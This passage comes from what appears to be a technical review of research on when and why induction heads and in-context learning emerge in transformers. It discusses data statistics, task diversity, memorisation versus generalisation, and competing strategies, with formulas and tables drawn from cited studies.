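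Other statistics mattered only in borderline cases. In fully synthetic data with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, heads formed only if a few tokens were very common and tokens also fell into categories whose members had similar successors. This supports Chan and colleagues' finding that skewed frequencies can help, but suggests that reliable repetition matters more.

Stronger induction heads don't necessarily mean better in-context learning. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed snippets of 20 random tokens, each repeated once, into the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. Induction heads became more active, but scores on tasks with worked examples did not consistently improve. Deleting the strongest induction heads hurt models trained only on natural text the most, so many of the extra heads were probably redundant. Sabry and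 Belz measured the heads only at the end of training, so their results can't show whether the snippets made the heads form sooner.

The small-model findings about whether induction heads form therefore carry over to language models better than the findings about when they form. Repetition matters in both settings, and skew does too, to some extent. It is still unclear how repetition affects the start of the rise. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary may delay induction heads by making copying harder, but Aoyama and colleagues did not vary the vocabulary in their runs on natural text. Model size seems to matter little, with no detectable effect on when the rise began across models from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

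### Are equal numbers of steps comparable?

The main objection to all these timing results is that changing the data also changes the task, the loss and how much a network can learn from each step. So a jump at step 5,000 on one dataset may not be meaningfully later than a jump at step 3,000 on another.

Even the direction of a shift can depend on the unit. Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of updates before induction heads begin to form is roughly

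$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{b^{0.37}\,c^{0.62}},$$

where $b$ is the number of sequences in each update and $c$ is their length in tokens. The number of tokens is $U \times b \times c$. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, raising the batch from 16 to 512 sequences moves the start from about 2,800 updates to 780, but from 46 million tokens to about 410 million. The larger batch makes the heads form earlier by one count and much later by the other.

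Doubling the context length has the same double effect, reducing the number of updates needed to reach the jump by 35% but increasing the number of tokens by 30%. In the experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, by contrast, longer sequences delayed the jump even when counted in updates. Their networks predicted only one answer per sequence, so extra tokens made the search harder without giving them more to learn from. A language model predicts every token, so a longer text also provides more training.

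Researchers can deal with this by matching the number of tokens as well as updates, as Sabry and Belz did. They could also count the useful examples, such as repeated pairs. If the jump always came after the same number of useful examples, the data would affect only how quickly the model sees them.

Dating the jump by a fixed percentage drop in the loss can also mislead when the number of labels changes. In the Omniglot task, guessing among all the labels gives a loss of $\ln 5 = 1.61$ with five labels and $\ln 15 = 2.71$ with 15, but the loss on the plateau is 0.69 in both cases. If a researcher dates the jump by when the loss falls to 40% of its initial value, the threshold with five labels is 0.64, which the network reaches during the jump. With 15 labels the threshold is 1.08, which the network reaches before the plateau begins.

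An accuracy threshold can mark different abilities in different datasets. Zucchet and colleagues dated the jump in associative recall to when accuracy reached 5%. A network that merely copies a random value from the context would pass that threshold with 16 pairs, where it scores 6%, but not with 32, where it scores 3%. They also tuned the learning rate because larger vocabularies and more pairs needed smaller rates, so slower updates may explain some of the measured delay.

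For language models, separating the loss by type of token is helpful. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) classes a token as predictable by induction if it and the token before it have already appeared as a pair in the context. In that paper's training data, 31.7% of tokens met this condition. If induction lowered the loss on these tokens by 1 nat, the average loss would fall by 0.32 nats. In a corpus where only 10% of tokens qualified, the average would fall by 0.1 nats, even though the network had learned the same thing. Plotting a separate loss curve for each type of token would remove this difference, and the curve for the other tokens would help show whether learning had become faster in general.

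If every network is tested on the same data, the test doesn't change with the training set. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested their models on words in sentences that none of the models had seen in training. Early in training, the models' predictions most closely tracked how common each word is, then how often it follows the previous word, and then longer sequences. The order was the same for models trained on two different corpora.

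They did not measure induction heads, but timing experiments on text need a control ability, and these phases could serve as one. Researchers could train on two corpora and check whether induction heads form later with one corpus than with the other while the early phases keep their usual timing.

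## Why can adding more tasks make each one arrive sooner?

In the Omniglot experiments, adding characters or labels delayed the jump, but adding new kinds of problem can make it arrive sooner. One transformer learned linear regression from its context in about a nineteenth of the usual number of steps when its training data also included five other kinds of problem, even though it had more to learn and saw fewer examples of each kind.

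Researchers use the term *task diversity* for two things, as Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. Suppose each training sequence shows examples of a hidden function, and the model has to predict the function's value for a new input. A *task* is one such function, for example $2x_1 - x_2$, and a *family* is a set of functions of the same form, for example all linear functions. Task diversity can mean the number of tasks drawn from one family or the number of families in the data. Experiments that vary the number of families mostly measure when the jump comes, while those that vary the number of tasks mostly measure which solution the network ends up with.

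### From one family to six

*Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon et al., 2024) varies the number of task families. Each sequence contains 120 inputs, which are lists of ten numbers, and gives the value of the same hidden function after each one. In linear regression, the function is a weighted sum of the ten numbers, and in sparse linear regression only three of the weights are nonzero. Quadratic regression uses a weighted sum of products of two of the numbers. Leaky ReLU regression takes a weighted sum of the ten and halves it if it is negative. In sparse parity, every number is +1 or −1, and the function is the product of two or three of them, which the model has to identify.

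Every sequence uses a newly drawn function, so the regression families always contain an unlimited number of tasks, and only the number of families changes. Each training step uses 64 sequences in total, divided equally among the families. The table shows the average number of steps before a 12-layer transformer left the plateau on each family.

| Families trained together | Linear | Sparse linear | Quadratic | Leaky ReLU | Parity of two | Parity of three |
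|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 33,800 | 17,100 | 9,700 | over 1,000,000 | over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 17,500 | 9,900 | 3,700 | 26,500 | 60,300 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,300 | 5,100 | 2,300 | 6,600 | 9,600 |
| 4 | 3,500 | 4,000 | 3,200 | 2,600 | 4,700 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 2,600 | 3,200 | 4,800 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 1,900 | 2,300 | 3,200 |

The saving is even larger in examples than in steps, because linear regression made up only a sixth of each batch when the model trained on six families. The model needed about 2.3 million linear regression sequences to leave the plateau when it trained on that task alone, but about 20,000 when it trained on all six.

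Even the easiest family is learned sooner when trained with the others, so the speedup can't come only from the model learning the easiest family first and transferring what it learned to the rest. Leaky ReLU regression, the easiest family, took 9,700 steps when trained alone, but with six families the model had left all six plateaus by step 3,200.

The method for dating the jump is also sound. Kim and colleagues scaled each family's loss so that its plateau was at about 1, and counted the model as escaping the plateau when the scaled loss, averaged over 100 steps, fell below 0.8. The threshold therefore marks the same relative improvement in every family, which avoids the problem with fixed thresholds in the Omniglot task. Full learning usually followed within a few thousand steps.

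The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In another experiment, half of the sequences came from one family and an eighth from each of four others. The mixture again shortened the plateaus, but linear regression alone took only 2,800 steps, compared with 2,000 in the mixture. Plateau lengths for a single family evidently vary a lot between setups, so the nineteenfold speed-up may not be typical.

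### Other networks, word tasks and an exception

Kim and colleagues also found the effect outside transformers, in Mamba and Hyena, two sequence models that do not use attention. Adding linear regression shortened the plateau for quadratic regression and for the parity of two inputs, and adding quadratic regression shortened it for the parity of three inputs.

Adding tasks also sped up learning in a simple word task. Each example in the prompt contained four words and an answer, which was always the word in a certain position. The model had to infer the position from five examples. A GPT-2 model trained only on this task was still on the plateau after 180,000 steps. When the training data also included a version with two words per example, the model left the plateau after 3,200 steps. Mixing in a task about the lengths of words also helped.

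Regbench is an exception. Its sequences come from randomly generated automata, simple machines that produce strings by fixed rules. Training on Regbench and quadratic regression together shortened the plateau for quadratic regression but not for Regbench. This makes a general speed-up a less likely explanation, because it should have helped Regbench too. Kim and colleagues describe their finding as a general tendency rather than a universal law.

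Kwon and colleagues repeated the main comparison with a smaller GPT-2 model. The model's loss fell much sooner when it trained on linear, sparse linear and leaky ReLU regression together than on any of them alone.

### What the model knows on the plateau

On the plateau, the model already uses its context to some extent. Each family has a best prediction that can be made without knowing which function produced the examples. If the weights in linear regression average 0.5, for instance, that prediction is half the sum of the inputs. Kim and colleagues found that the model's outputs matched these predictions very closely. When they mixed several families, the outputs matched the prediction for the right family, so the model must have used the examples to identify the family but not the particular function.

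This explains why accuracy on the parity task's plateau is about 55% instead of 50%. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten inputs. If five inputs are −1 and five are +1, then 25 of the 45 pairs contain one of each and have the product −1, so guessing −1 is right 56% of the time even without knowing the hidden pair. Averaged over all possible inputs, the best guess is right 55% of the time.

The Omniglot model reached a similar plateau, where it had narrowed the answer to the two labels in the context but could not choose between them. In both cases, the model still had to learn to use the relation between the inputs and answers in its context.

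### Does learning one task prepare the model for another?

Kim and colleagues suggest that the families share some structure, that the difficulty of learning this structure causes the plateau, and that training on several families together makes it easier to learn. They tested the first two ideas by training a model on one family, saving it just as it left the plateau, and then training it on another. The saved model left the second plateau much sooner than a new model. The same happened with the word tasks. Saved models also tended to learn the second family completely in less time, though less consistently.

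A saved model might have advantages that have little to do with in-context learning (ICL). For example, its weights are no longer small and random, and it has learned to process inputs in this format. A good control would start from a model that has these advantages but has learned a different mechanism.

The retrieval task comes close to this. It uses 1,024 random keys, each with four possible values. A sequence lists 119 of the keys, each followed by one of its values, and ends by repeating one key. The model must give the value that followed that key earlier in the sequence. Since this value varies between sequences, the model can't rely on a memorised answer. An induction head solves the task directly.

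Starting from a model that had just learned retrieval did not significantly shorten the plateaus for regression or parity. The retrieval models had already trained for 50,000 or 105,000 steps on inputs of the same format, so a general head start was evidently not enough to shorten the plateaus. This strengthens the evidence from the other transfers.

It is also evidence against treating every jump in ICL as the formation of an induction head. If the regression plateau lasted until an induction head formed, supplying one should have removed most of the plateau, but it did not. An induction head is of little use in regression because the random inputs almost never repeat. The parity tasks have only 1,024 possible inputs, so the final input has appeared earlier in about 11% of sequences, and copying would help only in those.

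Connecting neighbouring positions is probably not the main cause of the regression plateau. To learn a function from examples, the model has to connect each input with the value in the next position. A retrieval model has to make the same kind of connection, using the previous-token head, the first part of the induction mechanism. Yet starting from a retrieval model did not help with regression. The retrieval model may, however, have stored the connection in a form that regression could not easily use.

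The null result is limited because Kim and colleagues inferred the induction head from the task and did not check attention patterns to verify it. The result also doesn't conflict with Olsson and colleagues' findings on language models, because ordinary text contains a lot of repetition and copying is a large part of what their ICL score measures. It does show that a plateau followed by a jump in ICL isn't enough to identify the mechanism.

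No one has identified the structure that the tasks share. Kim and colleagues think it must include a procedure for working out a function from examples. If Mamba and Hyena learn the same thing, it can't depend on a particular arrangement of attention heads. Gopalani and Hu found that transformers on a plateau tend to repeat the same output, and that their internal vectors for different tokens become nearly parallel. They also saw this early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo. Another possibility, then, is that the tasks share the need to make these vectors less parallel, but the transfer experiments did not test this.

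### How several views of the same features can help

Suppose two tasks depend on the same hidden features, $p$ and $q$. A task that reveals only $p + q$ leaves many possible values for each feature, but adding a task that reveals $p - q$ determines both. Kim and colleagues built a toy model on this idea, in which a small network had to learn 15 outputs, all computed from the same ten hidden features of the input. The plateau was much shorter when the ways of combining the features were drawn from 15 different distributions than when they all came from a single distribution and so resembled each other more.

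The toy model has no context, so we can't use it to learn what regression and parity have in common. It does show that using the same features in varied ways can shorten a plateau without extra outputs.

Kwon and colleagues developed a theory for a one-layer transformer with linear attention, which leaves out the step that turns scores into proportions. Each family is a set of linear functions whose weights lie along certain directions. Two families have $r$ directions each and share $s$ of them, so together they cover $q = 2r - s$. Let $\lambda_i$ be the strength of direction $i$ in the queries and keys, and $v$ a number in the value matrix that all directions use. The model has learned a direction when $v\lambda_i^2 = 1$. Up to a constant that depends on the learning rate, the strengths follow

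$$\frac{d\lambda_i}{dt} = \sigma_i\,(1 - v\lambda_i^2)\,v\lambda_i,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the amount of signal in that direction.

Queries, keys and values multiply one another, so the model has a plateau for the same reason as the product model in the clamping experiments. The shared directions occur in both families and have twice as much signal as the others. They grow first and increase $v$, which then makes the remaining directions grow quickly. If the starting weights are very small, the plateau with two families is shorter than with a single broad family covering all $q$ directions, by the factor

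$$\rho = \frac{1+\kappa}{1+\sqrt{\kappa}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{s}{q}.$$

The factor is 1 when the families share nothing or everything. Its lowest value is 0.83, at $\kappa \approx 0.17$, so the largest possible reduction is about 17%. The reductions in the experiments with six families were far larger.

The comparison is also a different one. Kim and colleagues compared a mixture with each of its own families trained alone, and Kwon and colleagues compared it with one broad family. Consider two families of eight directions each that share four, so that they cover twelve. The formulas give these plateau lengths in arbitrary units:

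| Training data | Plateau length |
|---|---|
| one broad family with all 12 directions | $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$ |
| both narrow families | $16/(\sqrt{12}+\sqrt{4}) \approx 2.93$ |
| one narrow family alone | $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ |

The mixture beats the broad family by 15% but is slightly slower than a narrow family alone. In this theory, a mixture of two partly overlapping families never beats the faster of the two trained alone. The theory therefore explains how shared structure can be learned first and help the rest, but not why adding a family makes the original one arrive sooner.

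The predicted order appeared in GPT-2, which Kwon and colleagues trained on ordinary linear regression and on a sparse version that uses only five of the ten inputs. The overall plateau ended as the model learned the sparse version, and it learned the ordinary version shortly afterwards. However, the sparse version is also simpler, so the model might have learned it first even if doing so had not helped it learn the ordinary one.

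### More tasks from one family

The effect of the number of tasks is easier to see when the training functions come from a fixed list that the network could memorise. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Their transformers learned linear regression with eight inputs and up to 16 noisy examples per sequence. Each function's weight vector came from a list of $M$ vectors chosen before training.

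A network can solve this by memorising the list, checking which entries fit the examples, and averaging those. It can instead use ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the weights from the examples and works just as well for functions outside the list. Memorising the list gives the lower training loss.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's predictions matched the memorised list. Training on more sequences from the same tasks moved the network towards the memorised list below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (about 16,000 to 33,000), and towards ridge regression above it. Doubling the length of training did not move the threshold, so the threshold concerns which solution the network reaches, not when it reaches it.

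Raventós and colleagues also measured timing in a smaller network, whose threshold was lower. Below that threshold, the network first moved towards ridge regression, the general solution, and then switched to memorising the list of tasks. The switch came later with more tasks, in proportion to $M^{0.47}$, so doubling the number of tasks delayed it by about 39%. Above the threshold, the learning curves looked much like those with an unlimited number of tasks, so there is little sign that extra tasks made the network reach ridge regression sooner.

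*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) later found a similar change in the final solution, from memorising to generalising, in several settings, measured after 100,000 steps. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) adds that the spread of the tasks matters as well as their number. Its 480 models trained on 4 to 2,048 tasks drawn from a narrow or wide range of directions. Even with 2,048 tasks, the models handled new tasks very different from the training tasks only if the training range was wider than about 120°.

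Bai and Huang (2026) show in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* that this kind of transition doesn't require a plateau. They fixed the values in a linear attention model and merged the queries and keys into one matrix, so the model no longer multiplies trainable factors together. Every component of the weights then approaches its final value exponentially, fastest at the start. When the training data contain few tasks, the model can still fit them without learning to solve new ones. The number of tasks can therefore change what a network learns even if nothing changes abruptly during training.

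### Four phases in Markov chains

Researchers can follow the final solution and the timing together by training models on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of ten-state chains, using a setup from *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024).

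The network can predict from how common each state is or from which state tends to follow which. It can measure either statistic in the context, or use it to recognise a chain it has memorised. This gives four strategies, and the number of chains determines which appear.

| Number of chains | Course of training |
|---|---|
| below about 94 | measures how common states are, then memorises the chains |
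| about 94 to 7,000 | measures how common states are, jumps to measuring what follows what, later memorises the chains |
| above about 7,000 | measures how common states are, jumps to measuring what follows what, and stays there |

The jump comes from an induction head that averages what followed every earlier occurrence of the current state. The number of chains determines whether the jump happens and how long the new ability lasts, but above 94 chains it doesn't affect when the jump happens. Of 64 runs with exactly 94 chains, some jumped early and the rest had not jumped after 50,000 steps.

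Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold as a race between memorising the chains and forming the induction head. More chains take longer to memorise, but the head forms at the same speed. If the network memorises the chains first, there is little error left to drive the formation of the head. To test this, they slowed the training of attention to the previous state without changing what the network could compute, which roughly doubled the threshold. They also labelled each sequence with its chain, which speeds up memorisation, and the threshold rose about tenfold. Both shifts were in the predicted direction. A limit on how much the network can store would not explain the first shift, but it probably does explain the upper threshold, near 7,000.

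If the number of chains doesn't set the time of the jump, other features of the data must. Gibson and colleagues derived that when the network predicts only the final state, the time before the jump should grow roughly as $N/\log N$ for sequences of length $N$, and their simulations matched this. They also found that the head starts learning because of a small statistical correlation. In a random chain, the state before the current one is slightly more likely than usual to come next, so early training pushes the network to attend to it. When they removed this correlation by redrawing the second-to-last state, attention to the previous state at first grew in proportion to $t^2$ instead of $t$, as their theory predicted.

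Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) show in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* that a network can generalise without seeing many separate chains. They trained networks on up to 10,000 chains with 30 states and measured the result after 10,000 steps. Large networks memorised when there were few chains and generalised when there were many. But a single chain was enough if the researchers randomly relabelled its states in every sequence, because the network could no longer memorise which state follows which.

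### Why more labels delay the jump but more families hasten it

The effect of adding classes depends on whether the network can memorise them. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on items that always kept the same label. The network memorised the labels and never learned to use the context when there were far fewer than 10,000 items, but it did learn to use the context when there were far more. In their theory, the context-based solution grows at a rate proportional to the error that memorisation has not yet removed. Extra items slow memorisation, which leaves more of that error, so the context-based solution grows faster. In the task of Singh and colleagues, memorising labels did not help, so extra characters or labels could only make matching or copying harder.

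Adding a family of problems leaves the existing ones as hard as they were and gives the network another source of training for whatever the problems share. Adding classes makes the same problem larger and may also make the shared part harder.

The sparse parity results show that a harder task can delay a jump in the same experiments in which extra families hasten it. Ten inputs give 45 possible pairs and 120 possible triples. In every mixture of two or more families, the jump came later on average for the parity of three than for the parity of two, but both jumps came much earlier as the number of families grew. This isn't a clean test, because the two parity tasks differ in more than the number of possible functions.

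A cleaner test would use the Omniglot task with either 50 or 100 characters, and with or without a second family of tasks. In the second family, the correct answer could be the label that does *not* belong to the query image, with a marker token indicating which rule applies. If this explanation is right, using more characters should delay the jump and adding the second family should hasten it, even when both changes are made in the same run. Clamping matching or copying during training would show which part of the circuit the second family helps the network learn.

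## Does an earlier, simpler strategy hasten the jump or delay it?

Training on one family of tasks can prepare a network for another, and learning a simple strategy for a single task might likewise prepare it for the final mechanism. Networks seldom go straight from guessing to that mechanism. The Omniglot model first learned to choose between the two labels in the context, and networks trained on Markov chains used how common each state was before they used which states tend to follow which. Such a strategy could train something the final mechanism needs, or it could get in the way. Researchers have tested this by changing a task so that the simple strategy no longer helps. The change made the jump much less reliable in one experiment and made it come sooner in another.

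### Picking any label from the context

*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2023) used a simplified version of the image-label task, with random vectors in place of images. Each sequence contains eight items with their labels, followed by a target item from the same class as one of the eight. There are 32 possible labels. In the runs that Reddy used to study the jump, many sequences contained new classes with random labels, so the network had to use the context. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier that outputs the label.

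In-context accuracy rose slowly for a long time, then jumped to 100%. During the slow phase, the network learned to pick one of the eight labels in the context at random, which raises accuracy from 1/32 (3%) to 1/8 (12.5%). At the same time, the target's attention in the second layer moved towards labels in general. Attention to the previous token and to the correct label, the two signs of an induction head, appeared only at the jump.

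Two things therefore changed during the slow phase, and either might have prepared the jump. The target began to attend to labels, and the network began to output labels from the context. To separate them, Reddy built a smaller model with only three attention parameters:

- $\beta_1$ sets how strongly each token attends to the previous one in the first layer.
- $\alpha$ sets how strongly the target attends to tokens that follow a matching item.
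- $\beta_2$ sets how much extra attention the target gives to labels, whether or not they are correct.

This model made the same kind of jump. When Reddy fixed $\beta_2$ at zero, the jump remained and the induction head developed in the same way. This rules out two hypotheses, at least for the small model. One was that attention to labels leads directly to the induction head. The other was that learning to output labels from the context leads to attention to labels, which then leads to the head.

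Learning to output labels from the context might still have prepared the jump without changing attention. Reddy tested this by using only eight labels, so every context contained each label exactly once. Picking a random label from the context is then no better than guessing, and the slow phase disappears. Only two of six runs found the in-context solution, while the other four learned slowly and settled on a worse one. The full network also learned to use the context reliably when there were more labels than items in the context, but not when the numbers were equal.

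Greater difficulty is an unlikely explanation. In the clamping experiments, extra labels slowed copying, so using eight labels instead of 32 should have sped it up.

### Why the jump needs a first push

Reddy explains the result with a simplified loss. Let $N$ be the number of labels in the context and $L$ the number of possible labels. The classifier has one parameter, $\xi$, which measures how well it recognises a label when the attention layers pass it on. The loss is

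$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (L-N)e^{-z'}\right),$$

where

$$z = \frac{e^y-1}{e^y+2N}\,\xi, \qquad z' = \frac{e^y}{e^y+2N}\,\xi, \qquad y = \alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta_1}}{e^{\beta_1}+N}.$$

Here $z$ is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the context, $z'$ is its lead over labels absent from the context, and $y$ measures the extra attention the correct label receives. The parameters are nested, since $\beta_1$ affects the loss only through $y$, and $y$ affects it only through $z$ and $z'$.

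Training starts with all three parameters at zero. Then $y = 0$ and $e^y - 1 = 0$, so $z$ is zero whatever the value of $\xi$. A better classifier can't yet tell the labels in the context apart, because they all receive equal attention. It can tell them from the absent labels, since $z' = \xi/(2N+1)$. The gradient for $\xi$ is therefore

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\xi} = -\frac{1}{L}\left[(N-1)\cdot 0 + (L-N)\cdot\frac{1}{2N+1}\right] = -\frac{L-N}{L(2N+1)}.$$

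With 8 items and 32 labels this is −0.044, a small gradient that makes $\xi$ grow slowly. With $L = N$ it is zero. In both cases, the gradients for $\alpha$ and $\beta_1$ are zero at the start, because the first is proportional to $\xi$ and the second to both $\alpha$ and $\xi$. The classifier therefore learns during the slow phase, and the attention parameters can learn only once the classifier has begun to work.

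The first push also determines the direction of learning. When $L = N$, the starting point is a saddle, and close to it

$$z \approx \frac{\alpha\,\xi}{(N+1)(2N+1)}.$$

The loss falls if $\alpha$ and $\xi$ are both positive or both negative. When both are negative, the network attends away from the correct label and lowers the scores of the labels it does attend to. This helps at first, but Reddy found that it leads to the worse solution. If some labels are absent from the context, training always pushes $\xi$ in the positive direction.

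This account implies that an early strategy might make the jump more reliable even if it barely improves accuracy. With nine labels instead of eight, picking a label from the context raises accuracy only from 11.1% to 12.5%, but it still pushes $\xi$ in the right direction. Reddy also suggests that weight tying, which uses the same weights to represent tokens at the input and score them at the output, may make the slow phase unnecessary, because the classifier would recognise labels from the start.

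The simplified loss leaves out part of how having many labels slows learning. In the formula, more labels strengthen the first push, but on Omniglot they delayed the jump. The model uses one value of $\xi$ for all labels, while a real network has to learn each label separately.

### Counting states in a Markov chain

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied an early strategy that seems to delay the jump. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on sequences from Markov chains, usually with two or three states. Each sequence came from a new random chain, so the models had no fixed chain to memorise.

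The networks began by giving every state the same probability, then went through the two stages already described for Markov chains. They first predicted from how often each state had occurred (the *unigram* strategy). After a long plateau, they jumped to predicting from what had followed the current state (the *bigram* strategy). In the sequence A A C B A A C B A A C, the unigram strategy favours A, which makes up 6 of the 11 states, while the bigram strategy favours B, which followed both earlier Cs. The attention patterns at the jump were those of an induction head.

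Edelman and colleagues removed the unigram strategy by using chains in which every state is equally common in the long run, though the next state still depends on the current one. In a two-state chain, for example, both states have the same chance of repeating. Counting states is then no better than guessing. Networks trained only on these chains went through one transition instead of two, with no unigram plateau, and still did well on ordinary chains.

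Edelman and colleagues then compared these networks with others trained on a mixture in which a quarter of the sequences came from chains where the next state doesn't depend on the current one. For those chains, the unigram strategy is the best possible. Both groups saw the same sequences from the first kind of chain, and the researchers counted only those when comparing progress. The induction head formed later in the networks trained on the mixture, which also reached a slightly lower final loss. The comparison used ten random seeds and chains with four states. The researchers show the delay in a graph but don't give a number for it.

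The mixture is a better test than an earlier experiment by the same researchers, which moved gradually from chains where counting is useless to chains where it is the best strategy. Learning was faster when counting was less useful. But as counting becomes more useful in those chains, the current state also becomes less informative, so there is less reason to form an induction head. The mixture avoids this problem because the sequences that call for an induction head stay the same.

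However, the extra sequences could cause a delay even if the unigram strategy did no harm, because training on them also directly discourages the model from using an induction head. When the next state doesn't depend on the current one, an induction head predicts worse than counting because it uses only part of the context, about a quarter with four equally common states. A useful control would replace the extra sequences with completely random ones, where all four states are equally likely at every step. An induction head would still make predictions worse, but counting would not help. If the delay disappeared, the unigram strategy would be the likely cause of the original delay.

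### How counting could misdirect the first layer

Edelman and colleagues also analysed a minimal model of the two layers. The score for state $i$ at the current position is

$$f_i = \sum_{t:\,x_t = i}\ \sum_{j\ge 1} v_j\,W(x_{\text{now}},\,x_{t-j+1}).$$

The weights $v_j$ represent the first layer, where $v_1$ is the weight on a token itself and $v_2$ the weight on the token before it. The second layer is the table $W$, which compares the current state with the state the first layer supplies. An induction head needs a large $v_2$ and a $W$ that is large only for equal states, whereas the unigram strategy needs a large $v_1$ and a $W$ with the same value everywhere.

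If all the weights start equal, the first training step moves $W$ in the right direction, because the entries for equal states grow about four times as much as the others. The same step does not make the first layer favor the previous token. For sequences of length $T$, the first-layer weight $v_j$ grows in proportion to $(T-j+1)(T-j+2)$, so with 100 tokens the current token's weight grows the most and the previous token's grows about 2% less. The previous token gets the largest weight only on the second step, once $W$ has begun to match equal states.

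If $W$ learns slowly, the first layer moves towards the current token while the second layer is still nearly uniform. This combination is the unigram strategy. When all states are equally common, the main term pushing the first layer towards the current token disappears. This explains why making counting useless could help the first layer.

One weakness of the theory is that the minimal model spends little or no time on the unigram strategy when it is trained in full. The calculation also covers only two steps and two states. It explains why the first layer might start in the wrong direction, but not why a real transformer then stays on the plateau for so long.

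The minimal model may also explain why Reddy found the opposite effect. It adds up occurrences of each state directly, so it copies perfectly from the start and the unigram strategy can't help it learn to copy. In Reddy's network, the classifier first had to learn to recognise 32 labels. Edelman and colleagues' transformers did have to learn copying, but this was probably easy with only two to four states. An early strategy may therefore help more when the vocabulary is large.

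### A competitor that shares part of the circuit

A strategy can also both help and hinder the same mechanism. In the image task from *Strategy Coopetition*, each character kept the same label throughout training, and the context always contained another labeled example of the query's character. The network could therefore get the label from that example or remember it from training.

It did both, at different times. In-context learning (ICL) appeared first and later faded, as Singh and colleagues had found in larger transformers in 2023. The strategy that replaced it, *context-constrained in-weights learning*, outputs the memorised label only if that label appears in the context. Suppose A always has the label 7 in training and B the label 3. If a test sequence swaps them to give A 3 B 7 A, ICL outputs 3 and the context-constrained strategy outputs 7.

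Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. Singh and colleagues found that they used nearly the same second layer, which attended to a label and copied it. The first layer changed, as its heads stopped attending from each label to the character before it and attended to the label itself. Putting the final second layer into earlier checkpoints hardly changed the network's behaviour, except at checkpoints from before the first jump. Keeping the first layer as it was at one checkpoint prevented the later change of strategy.

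Sharing the second layer explains why ICL appeared quickly when the data allowed both strategies, while a network stayed on a long plateau when only ICL worked. As in Reddy's experiment, removing another strategy made the jump harder. The transplant experiments described earlier support this explanation, since second-layer weights from the other strategy helped ICL to form.

The context-constrained strategy helps ICL emerge, but it can also prevent this jump if it develops too far. Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only the context-constrained strategy could solve, then switched them to data that ICL could also solve. ICL appeared for a while if the switch came early, but never appeared if it came late.

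ICL doesn't seem to help the context-constrained strategy in return. Preventing the first layer from attending to previous tokens kept ICL from ever appearing, but the context-constrained strategy still developed at nearly its usual pace. So although ICL appears first, it isn't a necessary step towards the strategy that replaces it.

### Why in-context learning fades, and how to keep it

The minimal model in *Strategy Coopetition* extends the product model from the clamping experiments to two mechanisms that share parts. With single numbers in place of vectors, its loss is

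$$\mathcal{L} = \big[(1-abc)^2 + \mu\big](1-dbc)^2 + \gamma\,a^2d^2.$$

Both strategies use the second-layer parts $b$ and $c$. ICL also needs $a$, while the context-constrained strategy needs $d$. The last term penalizes having both $a$ and $d$, which compete for the first layer. $\mu$ is the error that remains when ICL is perfect and the other strategy is absent. In the simulations, $d$ took longer to learn than $a$ because it was a longer vector.

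Suppose ICL has fully formed, so that $a = b = c = 1$ and $d = 0$. The loss is then $\mu$, and gradient descent increases $d$ at a rate of $2\mu$. As $d$ grows, the competition term pushes $a$ down and ICL fades. If $\mu = 0$, the loss is zero and $d$ does not grow, so ICL, the faster strategy, stays.

In the original data, the example in the context was usually a different drawing of the query's character, so the model could fail to match the two. The context-constrained strategy depends on a fixed label rather than on this match. Singh and colleagues therefore made the drawing in the context identical to the query, which should bring $\mu$ close to zero, and ICL then lasted to the end of training. ICL also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer, but this is weaker evidence because it fades slowly in that model anyway.

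The result supports the model's prediction, but identical drawings also make matching easier to learn, so ICL might have benefited from forming faster as well as from leaving less error. Measuring how soon ICL forms with drawings of varying similarity would help separate these effects.

Fading also occurs outside Omniglot. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports a gradual switch from ICL to memorised answers in a different classification task, and networks trained on a moderate number of Markov chains also later memorised them. But ICL did not fade in Reddy's simulations, possibly because the networks were smaller and so worse at slowly memorising their training data.

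### Several circuits in a row

In the tasks so far, the correct answer appears in the context. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) removed the answer to study how a network learns to infer a task from examples. It used three tasks, each of which assigned its own labels to the same 64 classes of items. A sequence gave four labelled items and then a query that usually matched none of them, so the network had to work out which task applied and recall the query's label in that task.

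A two-layer network with one attention head per layer learned three circuits in turn. The first did not use the context and chose among the labels that the query has in different tasks, with an accuracy of 30–40%. The second also used the labels in the context, but without matching them to their items, and reached about 75%. The third paired each label with its item and reached 100%.

The second circuit works partly by elimination. In a simplified version with two tasks, the query has two possible labels. Every item has a different label, so if one of the two appears in the context it already belongs to another item, and the other must be correct. With $K$ classes and four examples this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and otherwise the network has to guess between the two. Its accuracy should therefore be

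$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1},$$

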